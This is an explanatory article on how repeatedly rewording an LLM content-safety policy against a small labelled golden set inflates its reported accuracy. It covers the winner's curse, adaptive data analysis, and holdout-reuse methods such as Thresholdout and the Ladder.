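# How tuning safety policies on small labelled sets inflates their reported accuracy

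## Tuning a written safety policy against labelled examples

A safety classifier labels content as allowed or prohibited under a set of rules. Social networks run these classifiers on posts and messages, and AI companies run them on chatbot prompts and responses. Many newer classifiers use a language model that receives each item along with a policy, which is a document containing the rules. A safety team usually tests its policy on a few dozen or a few hundred expert-labelled examples, rewords the policy where the model errs, and tests it again on the same examples. The score on those examples tends to rise as the team repeats this process, but it becomes a less reliable measure of how well the classifier will handle other content.

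### From thousands of labels to a written policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts the new method with an older one, in which people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a fixed policy and train a model to tell them apart. The model never receives the policy and has to infer the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common, so changing a rule means retraining the model.

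A policy-driven classifier takes the policy and the item as separate inputs each time it classifies. The moderators of a video game forum could write a paragraph on posts about cheating and start labelling posts with it the same day. This approach is also called *policy-as-prompt*, and *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) attributes its appeal to being able to edit a sentence instead of retraining a model. But OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy alone.

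Minor changes in a policy's phrasing or presentation can also change how a policy-driven classifier labels the same content, according to *Case as Judge* (2026). Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) report in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* that, in their experiments, the order of the categories mattered because a model tends to put an item in the first category that fits. When a hate speech policy did not explicitly list protected groups, the model often overlooked gender, for example, or protected hobbyists. An edit meant to correct the label on one post can therefore change the labels on several others, rightly or wrongly, and two drafts that a human reader would call equivalent may score differently on the same hundred posts.

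### The tuning loop

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (August 2023) describes the basic procedure. Policy experts write a policy and use it to label a small number of examples, known as a golden set. GPT-4 then labels the same examples from the policy, without seeing the experts' labels. The experts review the disagreements, ask GPT-4 to explain its labels, and clarify ambiguous definitions in the policy. They repeat this process "until we are satisfied with the policy quality". OpenAI reported that this cut the policy revision cycle from months to hours. The procedure does not include a final test on examples that the experts have not already reviewed.

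GPT-4 did not see the experts' labels, but the experts rewrote the policy with those labels in front of them. Suppose the model flags a joke between friends, "touch my fries and you're dead", which the experts labelled as allowed. They might add an exception for obvious exaggeration, which should help with thousands of other posts, or one for threats about food, which should help with very few. Either edit corrects the error and raises the score by the same amount.

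Current tools still use this loop. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models (anyone can download and run them) trained to apply whatever policy a developer supplies. The models output their reasoning along with a decision, and the diagram in OpenAI's announcement has an arrow marked "policy iteration" from the output back to the policy.

CoPE, short for Content Policy Evaluator, is a smaller model from Zentropi, a company that Willner and Chakrabarti founded. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe training it on identical posts with contradictory labels under different policies, so that it could succeed only by following the policy it was given. ROOST, an organisation that maintains open-source safety tools, puts the training data at about 60,000 labels in its documentation page *Zentropi CoPE*. Those labels taught the model to apply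 policies in general, but a user who brings a new policy still has to find out whether that policy works.

Tuning a written policy against labelled examples can be very fast. Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, described building a classifier for requests to undress real people in photographs. A solid first draft took thirty minutes, and refining the edge cases with real examples from the social network X took another thirty. Willner reported that the classifier performed well on those examples but had not been tested on a second dataset, and expected accuracy to be "somewhat lower on different examples".

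Increasingly, a language model writes the edits too. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes a method in which a model turns a pattern of labelling errors into a single IF/THEN rule, states when the rule does not apply, and adds it to the guidelines. The method requires abstract phrasing to discourage rules that depend on particular words. It also tells the model not to make changes that would cause it to mislabel examples it already labels correctly, which protects the score on the labelled set regardless of how the guidelines perform on other examples.

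Commercial tools use similar methods. Clavata's *Label Copilot* drafts a rule from a plain description, tests it, asks the user about the errors and redrafts. It needs at least three positive and three negative examples, and the user can insert the rule into the policy once it gets all the reviewed items right. Clavata's *Automated Policy Creation*, which generates a whole policy from labelled data, requires at least 10 examples per label, and Clavata recommends 40. LayerLens, which sells software for grading AI outputs, offers an optimizer called GEPA that tests variations of a grading rubric against the user's labels and picks the best.

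A candidate is a version of the policy that someone scores and may keep, and a round is one cycle of scoring, editing, and keeping or rejecting. Automation reduces the work of producing candidates and running rounds, so the same few examples can be used to choose among far more candidates than a human team would have written.

### Guidance on separate test examples

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives detailed advice on writing a policy but little on evaluating one. It recommends four parts (instructions, definitions, criteria and examples) and a length of roughly 400 to 600 tokens, the word fragments that models process. For evaluation, it suggests running a new policy through the model before launch to find overly broad definitions and borderline cases, and comparing alternative definitions on live traffic. It does not mention a golden set or advise keeping some labelled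 examples back for a final test.

The guide also recommends including in the policy four to six short labelled examples that fall near the boundary between violating and allowed content, but it doesn't specify where they should come from. If a team copies them from its golden set and then scores the policy on that same set, it has given the model the answers to those items.

In March 2026, OpenAI published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, which *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) presents as a starting point for developers to adapt. OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack* instructs developers to run a matching validation set before they ship any change. This is a real check, but the pack offers the same files for "prompt iteration and regression testing", so developers test the policy on the same examples they used to edit it. OpenAI's general guide, *Evaluation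 best practices*, does use a held-out set of 1,000 items in one worked example.

Other developers' advice is just as uneven. LayerLens recommends checking against held-out examples "if you have" them. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, the page for the current version of CoPE, reports results on posts and policies that appear nowhere in the training data, which is good practice for testing a model. The new version did worse on sexual content than its predecessor, and Zentropi advises users to address this by creating a policy "well-matched to your golden dataset". The split between training and test data protects Zentropi's own scores, but not the score a user gets after matching a policy to a golden set.

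### Three roles for labelled examples

Labelled examples can serve three purposes. A feedback set shows the editor, who may be a person or a model, where the policy makes errors. A selection set provides the scores used to choose which candidate policy to keep. A held-out set is used only to measure the finished policy. One optimizer presented at the 2026 AI Engineer World's Fair, a developer conference, keeps these sets strictly separate. It learns from clusters of errors in a "fit" set, accepts or rejects changes using a validation set, and doesn't use the test set until the loop has ended.

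A team with a single golden set often ends up using it as a held-out set, a feedback set and a selection set, usually without deciding to. Suppose a team has 100 labelled posts and writes the first draft of its policy without looking at them. The draft scores 82%, which is a fair estimate of its accuracy because the posts are held out. The team then reads the 18 errors, which makes the posts a feedback set. It writes three redrafts and keeps the one that scores 93% on the same posts, which makes them a selection set as well. The team then reports 93% accuracy in the launch document as if the posts were still held out, without having changed a label or done anything that looks like cheating.

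Adding new examples during tuning does not necessarily prevent inflated accuracy. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), participants refined a moderation policy with a system that generated new test examples and helped them explore cases similar to a failure. This is a sensible way to discover what a policy should cover, but examples gathered around known failures and then used to revise the policy are part of the feedback set, even if they are new.

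### Measuring a classifier

Suppose that experts have labelled 200 posts and a classifier with a fixed policy has labelled them too:

| | Classifier flags | Classifier allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: violating | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Experts: allowed | 12 | 148 | 160 |
| Total | 44 | 156 | 200 |

- Accuracy is the share of all posts that the classifier labels correctly: (32 + 148) / 200 = 90%.
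- Recall is the share of violating posts that it catches: 32 / 40 = 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of allowed posts that it wrongly flags: 12 / 160 = 7.5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged posts that really violate the policy: 32 / 44 = 73%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 76%.

Accuracy alone can mislead, since a classifier that flagged nothing would score 80% here. Precision depends heavily on how common violations are. If only 1% of a platform's posts break the rule, the same recall and false positive rate give a precision of about 10%.

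Most published comparisons use F1, and the figures for a single model vary widely. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) reports that the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, with 20 billion parameters, scored 82.9% on a moderation dataset from 2022 and 79.9% on ToxicChat, a set of user queries to a chatbot. The larger model, with 120 billion, scored 82.9% and 79.3%. On Zentropi's test, the smaller model averages 75%, against 81% for CoPE-B-A4B. On the adaptability test in *Shieldstral* (2026), which introduces a rival classifier, the smaller model scores 94.1% and Shieldstral 91.3%. OpenAI also uses a stricter internal measure, which counts an item as correct only if the model matches the golden labels under all of several policies at once. On this measure, it reports 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller.

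These numbers describe particular policies applied to particular posts, so a team can't use them to tell how accurate its own policy is. Public benchmarks are little help. Most do not disclose the guidelines their labellers followed, as Chakrabarti and colleagues point out, and in May 2026 ROOST described the lack of reliable benchmarks for safety models as a recurring complaint among practitioners. The golden set is therefore often the only evidence a team has of its policy's accuracy.

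Scores on small labelled sets are noisy even when nobody has tuned the policy on them. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n examples is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the true value lies within about two standard errors of the score 95% of the time. The 90% accuracy above has a standard error of 2.1 points, so the range is roughly 86% to 94%. Recall is measured on only 40 violating posts, so its standard error is 6.3 points and its range is about 67% to 93%. At Clavata's minimum of six examples, a policy that is right 70% of the time would get a perfect score about one time in eight.

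The standard error formula assumes that the examples are a random sample of the content that matters and that nobody used them to write or choose the policy. Tuning breaks the second assumption and biases the measured accuracy upward, which the standard error does not account for. This happens because edits fit the quirks of the examples, and because the best-scoring candidate is partly the luckiest one, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

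### Improvement and honest measurement

Whether tuning makes the classifier better is one question. Whether the reported score tells how much better is another, and to answer them a team needs the scores of both the first draft and the final policy, on the selection set and on held-out examples. An invented case:

| | Selection set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 80% | 79% |
| Final policy | 93% | 86% |
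| Gain | 13 points | 7 points |

Tuning raised accuracy on held-out examples by 7 points, but the reported score is still too high. Inflation, the final policy's score on the selection set minus its accuracy on held-out examples, is 93 − 86 = 7 points. Overstatement, the gain on the selection set minus the gain on held-out examples, is 13 − 7 = 6 points. The two differ by the gap between the first draft's scores on the two sets, which is 1 point here. If the policy's writers had seen neither set when they wrote the first draft, and both sets come from the same pool of content, that gap is due to chance and averages zero over many projects.

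The 13-point gain from tuning would have been entirely illusory if the final policy had scored 79% on the held-out set instead of 86%, and entirely real if it had scored 92%. The selection score is 93% in all three cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. One small held-out set doesn't separate them very precisely either. With 200 examples in each set, the standard error of the 7-point gap between 93% and 86% is about 3 points.

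A team choosing between its old policy and the new one mainly needs to know whether the new one is better. But if the team wants to let the classifier remove posts without human review, it needs to know the error rate itself, and an inflated score can mislead it badly even when tuning has improved the policy.

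## Why the best-scoring version looks better than it is

Suppose a team writes 20 versions of a policy, and each would label 85% of the platform's posts correctly. The team doesn't know they are equally good, so it scores them all on the same 200 labelled posts and keeps the version with the highest score. Each score has a standard error of 2.5 points, so most fall between 80% and 90%. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the highest score will average 89.7%, which is 4.7 points above the accuracy the platform will get.

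Each score is a fair estimate on its own. If the team had settled on version 7 before scoring anything, version 7's score would average 85%. Picking the top score afterwards favours versions that happened to suit these 200 posts, a bias known as the winner's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same bias in decision analysis, where analysts rank options by estimated value and the one they choose tends to turn out worse than estimated.

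The 4.7 points come from a standard result about the normal distribution. The largest of several random draws from one with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 averages 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100, according to the tables in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. Multiplying the figure for 20 draws, 1.87, by the standard error of 2.5 points gives 4.7.

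A team can overfit to the 200 posts by using them to choose a prompt, even though the language model never trains on them. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) compares choosing a prompt to choosing a setting in older kinds of machine learning: the model stays fixed, but the team still uses the labelled data to pick the winning version. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish which candidate looked best on the examples used in the search from how well the chosen one will do on fresh data, two questions that have the same answer when there is no search.

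Researchers make this mistake too. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) found 55 papers in one management journal that reported gains from data-driven decisions, and all but two used an evaluation method prone to the winner's curse. The paper also applied such a method to simulated data on placing refugees in cities. No placement rule could beat random assignment in that data, but the method estimated employment gains of around 60%.

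### Correcting for similar versions

Twenty rewordings of one policy are not independent, because they label most posts the same way. If two versions give a post the same label, they are both right or both wrong, so only the posts on which they disagree can put one ahead of the other.

Suppose two equally accurate versions disagree on 10% of the 200 posts. Each of those 20 posts is like a coin toss that gives a point to one version or the other, so the difference between their totals has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 posts (2.2 percentage points). The standard error of the difference is √(q/n), where q is the share of posts on which the versions disagree and n is the number of posts. This standard error is called paired because it compares the versions post by post. Treating the two scores as unrelated would give 3.6 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends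 the paired calculation whenever two models answer the same questions, because it gives a more precise comparison without needing more data.

The 2.2 points include chance error from two versions. Each version's share is 2.2/√2, or 1.6 points, so the best of 20 such versions will score about 1.87 × 1.6 = 3.0 points too high instead of 4.7. The rest of the original 2.5-point standard error reflects whether the 200 posts are easy or hard for every version, which moves all the scores together and doesn't affect which version scores highest.

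The general formula for equally accurate versions is:

inflation ≈ m × √(q / 2n)

Here m is the expected maximum of k normal draws, which is 1.87 when k is 20. The formula also covers the first example. Two independent versions with 85% accuracy disagree on 25.5% of posts, so the formula again gives 4.7 points.

To use it, a team needs a realistic value for q, which it can count from its own results. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models rewrite their own instructions, and the rewrites implied values of roughly 3% to 20%. At those rates, the best of 20 versions on 200 posts would score between 1.6 and 4.2 points too high. With q at 10%, the inflation in percentage points is:

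| Versions tried | 50 posts | 200 posts | 800 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Inflation falls with the square root of the number of labelled posts, so halving it takes four times as many labels. Inflation grows slowly with the number of versions tried. On 200 posts, an automated tool that tries 100 versions instead of 20 adds only about one percentage point, but trying just five versions on 50 posts inflates the reported accuracy by almost four points.

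Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) used a similar calculation in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* to judge two optimizers, GEPA and SkillOpt, that rewrite a model's instructions. On maths problems, each showed a gain of 6.0 points by its own measure. SkillOpt had tested 20 candidates on 50 problems. When the researchers simulated a search of that size in which no candidate was really better, the best-scoring candidate's median gain was 6.2 points. GEPA had tested only three candidates on 100 problems, and in the equivalent simulation the gain exceeded 4.9 points only one time in 20. On held-out problems, SkillOpt's gain fell to 0.4 points and GEPA's to 4.4.

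Giummarra and colleagues approximate the expected maximum with √(2 ln k), a common shortcut that is too high for small searches. For k = 20 candidates, it gives 2.45 instead of 1.87. They treat their result as an order-of-magnitude estimate and advise against using it as a threshold for accepting a candidate.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula overstates the bias when some versions really are better than others. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options whose estimated values have a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the winner's estimate is 0.85 too high on average. This falls to 0.54 if their true values are one standard deviation apart, 0.21 if they are two apart, and 0.07 if they are three apart. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). The original paper gave the last three as 0.22,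 0.05 and 0.00 because of an error in the simulation.

If three policies had true accuracies of 82%, 85% and 88%, with 1.6 points of noise in each measured score, the inflation would be only about 0.4 points, and the team would pick the best policy about nine times in ten. The equal-accuracy case probably describes late tuning better, when the team has fixed the obvious problems and is comparing small wording changes.

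Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove more generally that the bias can't exceed σ√(2I), where σ is the noise in each score and I is the mutual information between the choice and the scores, which measures how much the choice depends on the noise. If the team chooses in advance, both I and the bias are zero. If it picks the best of k equally good and independent candidates, I is ln k, which gives the √(2 ln k) shortcut. If one candidate is far ahead, the team would choose it on almost any sample of posts, so I is small. For the same reason, 15 hopeless drafts among the 20 add very little bias.

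Writing one redraft at a time and keeping it if it scores higher is still selection, though it may not seem so, and a team can therefore underestimate the bias. Hu and Tang consider a single redraft that is truly worse than the current version by one standard error, which is 2.2 points with 200 posts and 10% disagreement. It will still score higher about 16% of the time, and when it does, its measured gain is 3.4 points too high on average. The team would then record an improvement of a little over one point and adopt a worse policy.

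A golden set can also provide less evidence than its number of posts suggests. A policy will tend to get ten variants of one scam message all right or all wrong, so they provide little more evidence than one message would. Miller found that accounting for such clusters tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

Language models also add noise, because they may label the same post differently on different runs. Running an unchanged policy five times and reporting the best run therefore also selects for luck. Averaging the runs reduces this noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that on a test of 164 programming problems, averaging reduces the paired standard error between two typical models from 4 points to between 1 and 2. But more runs on the same posts can't show how the policy would have done on a different sample.

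Finally, the formula assumes that the team wrote every version before seeing any scores. In practice, the winner of one round becomes the policy the next drafts must beat, and its lucky score carries over. Hu and Tang's model no longer applies once a loop reuses its selection set in this way, and the theoretical worst-case inflation from adaptive reuse is much higher than the formula gives.

### Recall is the least reliable score

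If only 30 of the 200 posts are violating and true recall is 80%, the standard error of recall is 7.3 points, almost three times that of accuracy. A team that chose the best of 20 independent versions by recall would report a recall of about 92% on average. The formula gives 94%, which is slightly too high because it doesn't account for the 100% limit on recall.

Teams rarely choose a version on recall alone, and the inflation in recall depends on the score they maximise. Suppose the 200 posts include 30 violating ones and the 20 independent versions all have a true accuracy of 85% and a true recall of 80%. If the team picks the version with the highest accuracy, its recall will look about 6 points too high and its false positive rate about 4.5 points too low. If the team instead gives violating and allowed posts equal weight, by adding recall to the share of allowed posts that the classifier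 leaves alone, recall will look roughly 12 points too high and the false positive rate less than 2 points too low.

Medical researchers have measured this effect with real patients. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, pooled data on 44,503 people, 10% of whom had major depression. They drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes and chose the questionnaire cutoff with the best equally weighted score in each sample. In samples of 100, the chosen cutoff ranged from 2 to 21.

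| People in sample | Overstatement of recall (points) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 |
| 200 | 4.9 |
| 500 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 |

The share of healthy people whom the questionnaire correctly cleared stayed within one point of its true value throughout. When Levis and colleagues fixed the cutoff in advance, both measures were almost unbiased at every sample size. The scarcity of depressed patients only partly explains these results. Most healthy people also had very low scores, so lowering the cutoff could catch more patients while wrongly flagging few healthy people. A policy edit may not catch more violations with so few extra false alarms, so these figures are a rough guide to what a safety team should expect.

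### Writing rules to fit particular examples

The winner's curse would inflate scores even if nobody on the team read a post. Writing rules to correct particular errors adds a separate source of inflation.

Consider an invented policy that prohibits offers to sell or give away prescription medicine. The first draft scores 85% on a golden set of 200 posts, which is also its true accuracy. In each round, the team reads an error and adds a rule:

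| Post labelled wrongly | Experts' label | Rule added | Golden set | New posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (first draft) | | | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| "Free inhaler spacer, collect from Leeds" | Allowed | Allow equipment that contains no drug | 87.0% | 86.8% |
| "Half a box of cat flea tablets, £5" | Allowed | Allow medicine for pets | 88.5% | 86.9% |
| "got 30 blues, dm me" | Violating | Treat a number followed by "blues" as an offer of pills | 89.5% | 86.9% |
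| "Mum's gone into a home, cupboard of creams going free" | Allowed | Allow giveaways by relatives of people who have moved into care | 90.0% | 86.7% |

The equipment rule states a real principle, and nearly all of its gain carries over to new posts. The pet rule correctly allows the sale of flea tablets, but it also allows someone to sell a dog's opioid painkillers. The rule about "blues" catches some dealers but also wrongly flags a man selling 30 blues records. The last rule corrects the classification of only one post in the golden set, and it would let a family give away leftover morphine. The expert may have mislabelled that post by overlooking that some of the creams needed a prescription. If so, the team has written the expert's mistake into the policy.

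The final score is 3.3 points too high, even though the team wrote only four redrafts and never chose between rival versions. The formula for the best of four candidates, with 10% disagreement, gives only 1.6 points of inflation. Counting candidates is therefore not enough to estimate inflation when the editor has read the examples.

An editor who sees only a score learns very little about individual posts. A score on 200 posts can take 201 values, so it contains less than 8 bits of information. If the score is 85%, a list of the 30 errors adds about 118 bits, because there are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 30 posts from 200. In a task with two labels, the editor can also work out the experts' label for every post from the list, since the classifier's label is wrong on those 30 and right on the rest. The editor can read the posts too, and so can write a rule that fits one of them exactly.

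Russo and Zou's result for classifiers supports the same conclusion. It assumes fixed examples with noisy labels, and it bounds overfitting according to how much information the classifier's final answers contain about those particular labels. A rule that exists only because of one label adds more of this information than a rule the editor would have written anyway, which adds little even if it applies to thousands of posts.

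The posts that prompted a rule are poor evidence of how well it works, but editors can still learn from reading the posts that a draft got wrong. The equipment rule came from reading one, and a team that saw only scores might have needed many more drafts to find it.

Experimenters can separate the two sources of inflation by showing the editor errors from a different set than the one used to select the best version. Hu and Tang did this in their main experiment, so only choosing by score could inflate the results. With 16 selection examples, the final scores were still 13 to 20 points too high.

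### The cost on a real platform

A few points of inflation can matter a great deal when violations are rare. Suppose 1% of a platform's posts violate the policy and the classifier's recall is 90%. The team has reported a false positive rate of 2%, but the true rate is 5%. For every 100,000 posts:

| | Reported rate (2%) | True rate (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Allowed posts flagged | 1,980 | 4,950 |
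| Total flagged | 2,880 | 5,850 |
| Precision | 31% | 15% |

If people review the flagged posts, they will have twice as much work as the team planned. If the classifier removes posts automatically, it will wrongly remove 5.5 posts for every violating one, instead of 2.2.

In a golden set where 30 of 200 posts violate the policy, the same two false positive rates give precision of 89% and 76%, and a team might reasonably accept either.

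The winner's curse alone could produce a gap this large. If 20 independent versions all have a true false positive rate of 5%, and a team picks the one that flags the fewest of the 170 allowed posts in its golden set, the rate it reports will average about 2%.

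## What theory says about reusing a held-out set

The winner's curse formula doesn't apply when a team looks at each score before writing its next version. Computer scientists call this adaptive data analysis, and since 2015 they have worked out how misleading the scores can become and which kinds of feedback limit the error.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) set out the basic model in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. An analyst can't look at the data directly, but can ask what share of it has some property, such as the share of posts that a policy labels correctly. A procedure estimates each answer from n random examples, and the analyst can use every earlier answer when choosing the next question. An answer is good if it is close to the true share in the whole pool of content. The paper studies how many good answers a procedure can give from n examples.

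### Why adaptive candidates cost more

Suppose first that a team fixes its policies in advance. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one policy's score on n posts misses its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²n). With k policies, the chance that any of the scores misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting that chance to 5% gives a margin of

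ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n)

With 200 posts, the margin is 9.6 points for one policy, 12.9 for 20 and 16.3 for 1,000. These margins are wider than the average inflation calculated earlier because they cover every score at once, 95% of the time. They grow in proportion to √(log k / n), where k is the number of policies and n is the number of posts, so adding candidates widens them only slowly.

The margin must be much wider when the editor sees each score before writing the next policy. The 21st policy then depends on the first 20 scores, so the margin has to cover every policy that the editor might have written after any possible run of scores. The number of possible runs multiplies with each round, so its logarithm grows roughly in proportion to k, and the margin grows in proportion to √(k / n).

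At that rate, the team would do about as well by splitting its posts into k parts and using a fresh part for each test, as Zrnic and Hardt (2019) observe in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*. With 20 tests and 200 posts, each test would use ten posts.

### The majority-vote attack

An upper limit of √(k / n) would matter little if nothing ever came near it. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a way to reach it without reading a single example. They were studying machine learning competitions, where entrants submit a list of labels for a test set and a public leaderboard shows their scores. With two possible labels, the attack has four steps:

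1. Make k lists of labels by tossing a coin for every item.
2. Submit each list and note its score.
3. Keep the lists that scored at least 50% and discard the rest.
4. For each item, take the label that most of the kept lists gave it, and submit the result.

On 200 items, a random list gets about 100 right, give or take seven. The kept lists average nearly 53%. Their extra correct labels fall on different items, so if the lists vote on each item, the correct label gets slightly more than half the votes on average. A majority vote among many such lists is therefore right far more often than a single list.

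Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, improves the attack by reversing every label in the below-average lists instead of discarding them, since a list that is 47% right becomes 53% right when reversed. On 1,000 items, this raised the leaderboard score from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions. The approximate averages for 200 items are:

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote |
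|---|---|---|
| 20 | 57% | 60% |
| 100 | 59% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 96% |

The true accuracy is 50% in every case. In Blum and Hardt's own test, the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 labels, and the final submission was still no better than chance on the other 8,000. The attack fixes all the random lists in advance, so the winner's curse formula describes the best single list well. The attack uses the scores adaptively only once, when it combines the lists.

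A safety team couldn't carry out this attack with a written policy, because a written policy can't produce an arbitrary list of labels. But a team does something similar when it tests small edits separately and merges the ones that help. Suppose it tries 20 useless rules on 200 posts. Each rule changes the labels of four posts that no other rule affects, and each change is as likely to be wrong as right. About six of the rules will raise the score by luck. If the team adds them all to the policy, the score will rise by 7.5 points on average, while true accuracy stays the same. Keeping only the best rule would have raised the score by about 1.7 points.

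### Differential privacy

Dwork and colleagues found a remedy in research on confidential data. An algorithm is *differentially private* if replacing any one example in its data barely changes the probability of any output. The replacement can make no output more than e^ε times as likely, so at ε = 0.1 an output's probability can rise by at most about 10.5%. The definition was meant to protect people whose records are in a database. Nobody can learn much about one person from an output that would have been almost as likely without that person's record.

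The same property limits overfitting. Suppose a private process uses 200 posts to produce a policy. If we replaced one of those posts with a new one from the same pool and ran the process again, it would no longer use the original post, but the chance that the resulting policy mislabels that post would hardly change. A private process therefore can't produce a policy that does much better, on average, on the posts it used than on new ones. The average error rate on the 200 posts must be at least e^−ε times the true error rate. If the true error rate is 15% and ε is 0.1, the error rate on the 200 posts averages at least 13.6%, so reported accuracy is inflated by at most 1.4 points on average.

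That argument covers only the average error. Dwork and colleagues show, as their main result, that large errors are also very unlikely. Two properties of differential privacy make this result useful for tuning. First, privacy losses add up predictably, so 20 answers with an ε of 0.005 each have a total ε of at most 0.1. Second, an editor who sees only private answers can use them in any way, including to write a new policy, without making the process less private.

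The simplest way to make a score private is to add random noise to it. Replacing one of 200 posts changes the score by at most half a point, so noise that averages 5 points in size gives an ε of 0.1 for a single score. To report 20 scores with a total ε of 0.1, the noise would have to average 100 points, which would make the scores meaningless. With 5,000 posts, the noise would average 4 points, and with 100,000 posts, 0.2 points.

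On large datasets, adding noise to the scores greatly increases the number of adaptive questions a held-out set can support. The number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the number of questions when scores are exact, but grows roughly with the square root of that number when they are noisy, so n examples can then support about n² questions.

### Thresholdout

Noise is wasteful when the editor isn't overfitting, because most scores then need no correction. The same team used this idea in an algorithm called Thresholdout, which it published in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015). Thresholdout needs two sets of examples. The analyst can study the training set freely, which makes it similar to a feedback set, but can learn about the holdout set only through the algorithm. For each candidate, the algorithm works as follows:

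1. Stop if the budget has run out.
2. Compute the candidate's score on both sets.
3. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds some noise, return the training score.
4. Otherwise, return the holdout score with noise added, deduct one from the budget and draw new noise for the threshold.

When the scores agree, the analyst learns only that the training score is about right, which reveals very little about the holdout set. The budget limits how often the algorithm can reveal more. If the holdout set is large enough, every answer given before the budget runs out is very likely to be within a chosen tolerance of the truth. The number of candidates can be exponential in n, as long as fewer than roughly n² of them overfit the training set.

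Dwork and colleagues tested the algorithm on synthetic data with nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label. An analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the training set and kept those that also had a large enough correlation, with the same sign, in the holdout set. The analyst then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier that gave each variable one vote.

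This ordinary and seemingly sound way of building a classifier produced one that scored over 63% on the holdout set, although its true accuracy was 50%. As with the 20 useless rules, the variables that passed the held-out check had done slightly better there by chance, and combining them added up those small gains.

When the analyst ran the same checks through Thresholdout, the classifier barely overfitted the holdout set, and its reported accuracy was close to its true accuracy. The threshold was 0.04, so a reported score could still be off by about 4 points. In a second experiment, 20 of the variables were related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier, so the algorithm had not simply hidden everything in noise.

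The noise in these experiments was smaller than the proof requires. Dwork and colleagues say the values in the proof are not meant for direct use, and they would be impractical at a safety team's scale. To guarantee answers within 10 points for 20 candidates, with a budget of one and 95% confidence, their theorem requires about 1.1 million holdout examples.

Using a 4-point threshold on small sets anyway causes a different problem. If a policy is 85% accurate, its scores on two sets of 200 posts will differ by more than 4 points about one time in four by chance. Successive versions of a policy label most posts the same way, so the gap will tend to persist from one version to the next, and the team could use up its budget without overfitting.

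### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm reports a new score only if that score beats the best reported one by more than a set margin, and it rounds the new score to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. It adds no noise. With a margin of 5 points, successive scores of 80%, 82%, 79% and 86% would be reported as 80%, 80%, 80% and 85%.

This defeats the majority-vote attack because very few random lists produce a new score. With a 5-point margin, the reported score can rise at most about 20 times, however many candidates the analyst submits. There are therefore far fewer possible runs of feedback to cover than with exact scores. Blum and Hardt prove that the error is at most of order

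(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

The number of candidates, k, appears only inside the logarithm, so trying many more of them does little harm. There is also a proof that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), even if the candidates are fixed in advance.

The Ladder's guarantee applies to the best score so far, not to each candidate's score, so a team using it wouldn't learn whether the 82% version was slightly better than the first or only luckier.

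Zheng simplified the algorithm and removed n from the logarithm. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a precision of 10 points needs about 1,000 examples, and one point needs about a million. The protection also weakens if one competitor has several accounts, since each account receives its own feedback. For the same reason, five colleagues who each tune a policy through a separate Ladder on the same posts, and share their results, would need about five times as many posts for the same guarantee.

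Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets its own margin with a significance test, so users don't have to choose one. Zheng found a simple way to exploit this version by submitting a list of half ones and half zeros, then swapping one pair of labels at a time.

### Limits on any method

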